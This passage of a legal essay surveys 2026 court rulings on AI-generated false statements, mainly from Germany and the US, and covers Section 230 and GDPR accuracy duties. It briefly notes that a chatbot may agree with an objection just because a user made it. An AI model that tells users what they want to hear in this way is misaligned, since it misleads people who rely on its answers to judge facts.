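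The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ruled on 28 May 2026, and the ruling became news in June. The case shows how an autocomplete suggestion and an AI summary can combine. Google's autocomplete offered the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) after the name of the publishers' online shop. When someone searched for the two together in January, the AI Overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices and gave advice on how to resist its bills. The first page it cited was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

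Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, so the rules for ordinary search results should apply. Under those rules, a German search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Federal Court had allowed this leniency because a search engine can't question whoever wrote each page it lists, and because people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an AI Overview, because Google can compare the summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can search without a summary. They treated the Overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

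They also pointed out that if Google were responsible only for obvious errors, as it argued, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some checking to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the websites instead, because the websites had never accused them of anything.

Google had also pointed to customers' complaints on review sites. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the accusations, and that Google had to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true. Under this ruling, a company can't justify a damaging statement just by showing that many people have made it.

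The judges gave Google's freedom of expression argument less weight than they would have given a human author's. Google could rely on the argument in principle, but the judges observed that an algorithm had produced the text and nobody had formed the opinion it expressed. They saw the Overview mainly as a commercial service.

The publishers won only in part. They failed to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt-collection company, and the court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The judges also refused to ban a general conclusion about dubious selling and debt collection. They regarded it as something readers might infer for themselves, although the first Overview had ended with very similar words. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and the text leaves readers no other reasonable conclusion, which could make it harder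 for people to win complaints about hints.

Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. A company spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry on the case lists the injunction as in force, and no appeal decision appears to have followed.

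### A second injunction, and a different view from Berlin

The Aachen case is closer to Marrowby's situation because it involves one person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had left his post as a professor at a university hospital in June 2026. In August, a colleague warned him about the search results for his name with "Freistellung" (release from duties). Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in its own text, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to him. All of these involved another former professor.

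The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either. The regional court in Aachen banned the statements on 24 September, less than four weeks after he learned of them. The court followed the Munich reasoning and added that Google had known about the error and refused to act.

The judges thought that checking would have been easy. They wrote that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This test is doubtful because a chatbot may agree with an objection just because the user made it, so it might also wrongly support a guilty person's claim of innocence. Comparing the answer with the cited pages, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

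German courts disagree about whether an AI answer is the platform's own speech. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two courts, in Munich and Aachen, now treat it that way. Four days after the Munich ruling, the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view. A perfume seller had complained that Google's AI features listed cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that an attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. In their view, the result depended entirely on what other people had published.

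This is a new form of the mirror defence, and it succeeded partly because of the type of case. The perfume seller relied on trademark and competition law, so it had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The seller also said it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a warning, and nobody suggested that the AI had invented the imitations. A summary that repeats its sources is more like a mirror than one that adds a connection that they don't contain, which always happens when a summary confuses two people.

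In the Frankfurt case, surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reported that the judges refused to issue an order because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". But the judges thought it quite possible that a false Overview could break competition law. None of these regional courts binds the others, so the disagreement will last until higher courts decide.

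### Fault, notice and disclaimers in the United States

Neither the publishers nor the doctor had to prove that Google was at fault. A German court can order a defendant to stop publishing a statement if it violates someone's rights and the defendant is responsible for it. An American plaintiff seeking damages for defamation usually has to prove fault too. A private person generally has to prove negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it and published it anyway.

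Fault is hard to apply to a language model because nobody at the company reads a sentence before the user does. Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as an accused embezzler, lost his suit against OpenAI partly because he couldn't show fault. The Georgia judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by industry standards, or that anyone there had known the statement was false or doubted it. The judge also ruled that releasing a chatbot that could make errors wasn't negligent in itself. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

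The judge also cited OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist who received the false answer had seen such warnings and had reason to doubt what he was reading. He soon found that it was untrue and didn't publish it. The judge held that a reasonable person in his position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. The ruling is final in that court, but it doesn't bind courts in other states, and its facts were unusually good for OpenAI. Marrowby's neighbours would be less likely than a journalist with the court papers to notice that an answer about her was wrong.

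Google made a similar argument in Munich, where its lawyers said that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse the person who made it. It compared the Overview to a newspaper headline, which a publisher can be liable for even if the article corrects it. It added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check all its sources.

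In Keene v. Google, the author James Keene sued over an AI Overview that described him as a murderer. Google relied on a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described its Overviews as starting points for research. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Thomas Durkin couldn't dismiss the case on the basis of the notice because the two sides disagreed about whether it had appeared. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, meaning someone who is prominent in connection with a particular subject, so he still has the difficult task of proving actual malice.

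Keene's best evidence may be his complaints. He says false statements continued for seventeen months despite them, and a warning makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. Volokh has argued that a company could be acting recklessly if it keeps producing a specific accusation after being shown that it is false. But an Overview can change with each search, and Keene's later examples don't all match the ones he first reported. Google will probably argue that knowing about one error doesn't mean it knew about the next. A new version of Keene's legal complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and what seems to be $250 million in another. Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

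The activist Robby Starbuck bases a more unusual theory of fault on the chatbot's supposed admission that Google deliberately biased it against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Judge Meghan Adams as calling the theory "sensational". She declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because she couldn't rule out that the AI was able to examine its own programming. She did not decide whether the theory is true. Internal records of what Google knew, and when, would be far better evidence than the chatbot's statements. Adams decided the motion on ordinary principles of defamation and left the new legal questions about AI for later.

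### What Section 230 might protect

Section 230 bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about Marrowby on a forum, she can usually sue the user but not the forum. The forum is generally protected even if it ignores her complaint. The protection doesn't cover unlawful content that the service helped to create.

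In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google from a claim over a misleading search result. Colin O'Kroley, a man in Tennessee, had found that the result displayed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The page was a list of court decisions, and the words belonged to the case above his, which had nothing to do with him. The association came only from co-occurrence. Google had shortened and reformatted the text, but it was still protected because all the words came from another website.

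If an AI Overview described O'Kroley as a child abuser in a new sentence, that sentence would be harder to attribute to the website. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates content does more than select it, so such AI might not qualify for protection under Section 230. Two of the law's original sponsors have said they don't think it covers AI-generated text. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 against Walters, and no appeals court seems to have settled the question.

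Some difficult cases fall between the two. A summary might copy a false sentence word for word from a web page, or paraphrase a rumour that appears on 400 pages. A court could protect the company for the copied sentence, because another site supplied it, but hold the company responsible for new wording. Companies would then have a reason to quote more and paraphrase less, which might reduce errors about people's roles but would not reduce the spread of popular falsehoods.

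### The duty to keep personal data accurate

People can also bring a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), without having to show damage to their reputation. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase it when it is wrong. It protects living people but not companies, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it.

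Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and was serving a 21-year sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the accusation and adjust its model.

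By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. Noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that a notice about possible mistakes doesn't cancel the duty of accuracy. The authority doesn't appear to have published a decision. Noyb had also filed a complaint in Austria in 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to Noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him.

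A company's legal duties depend largely on whether the model itself contains personal data or only its output does. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because it holds only numbers representing relations between fragments of words. On that view, people could demand corrections to what a chatbot writes, but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded later that year that the answer varies by model and depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. OpenAI may be able to satisfy the law with a filter if the law covers only the output. If it also covers the model, the company may have to change what the model has learned about Holmen, which developers can't yet do reliably for one person.

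### Why groups are rarely protected

All these claims came from people or companies that a reader could identify. Members of a large group usually can't sue for defamation over an insult to the group, because the statement isn't about any one of them. American courts rarely allow such claims for groups of more than about 25 people. If a search engine suggests that Asian parents are strict, or a chatbot keeps writing nurses as women, normally nobody can sue for defamation. The data accuracy rule doesn't help much, since a statement about millions of people isn't personal data about one of them.

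Groups therefore have to rely on other laws. French anti-racism organisations sued Google over suggestions that added "juif" (Jewish) to celebrities' names. They argued that Google was in effect compiling ethnic files, which French law forbids, and they settled in 2012 on undisclosed terms. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest search engines and platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. A regulator can enforce that duty without waiting for a victim to sue. But the duty concerns risks across a whole service, so a company could meet it and still show a particular stereotype.
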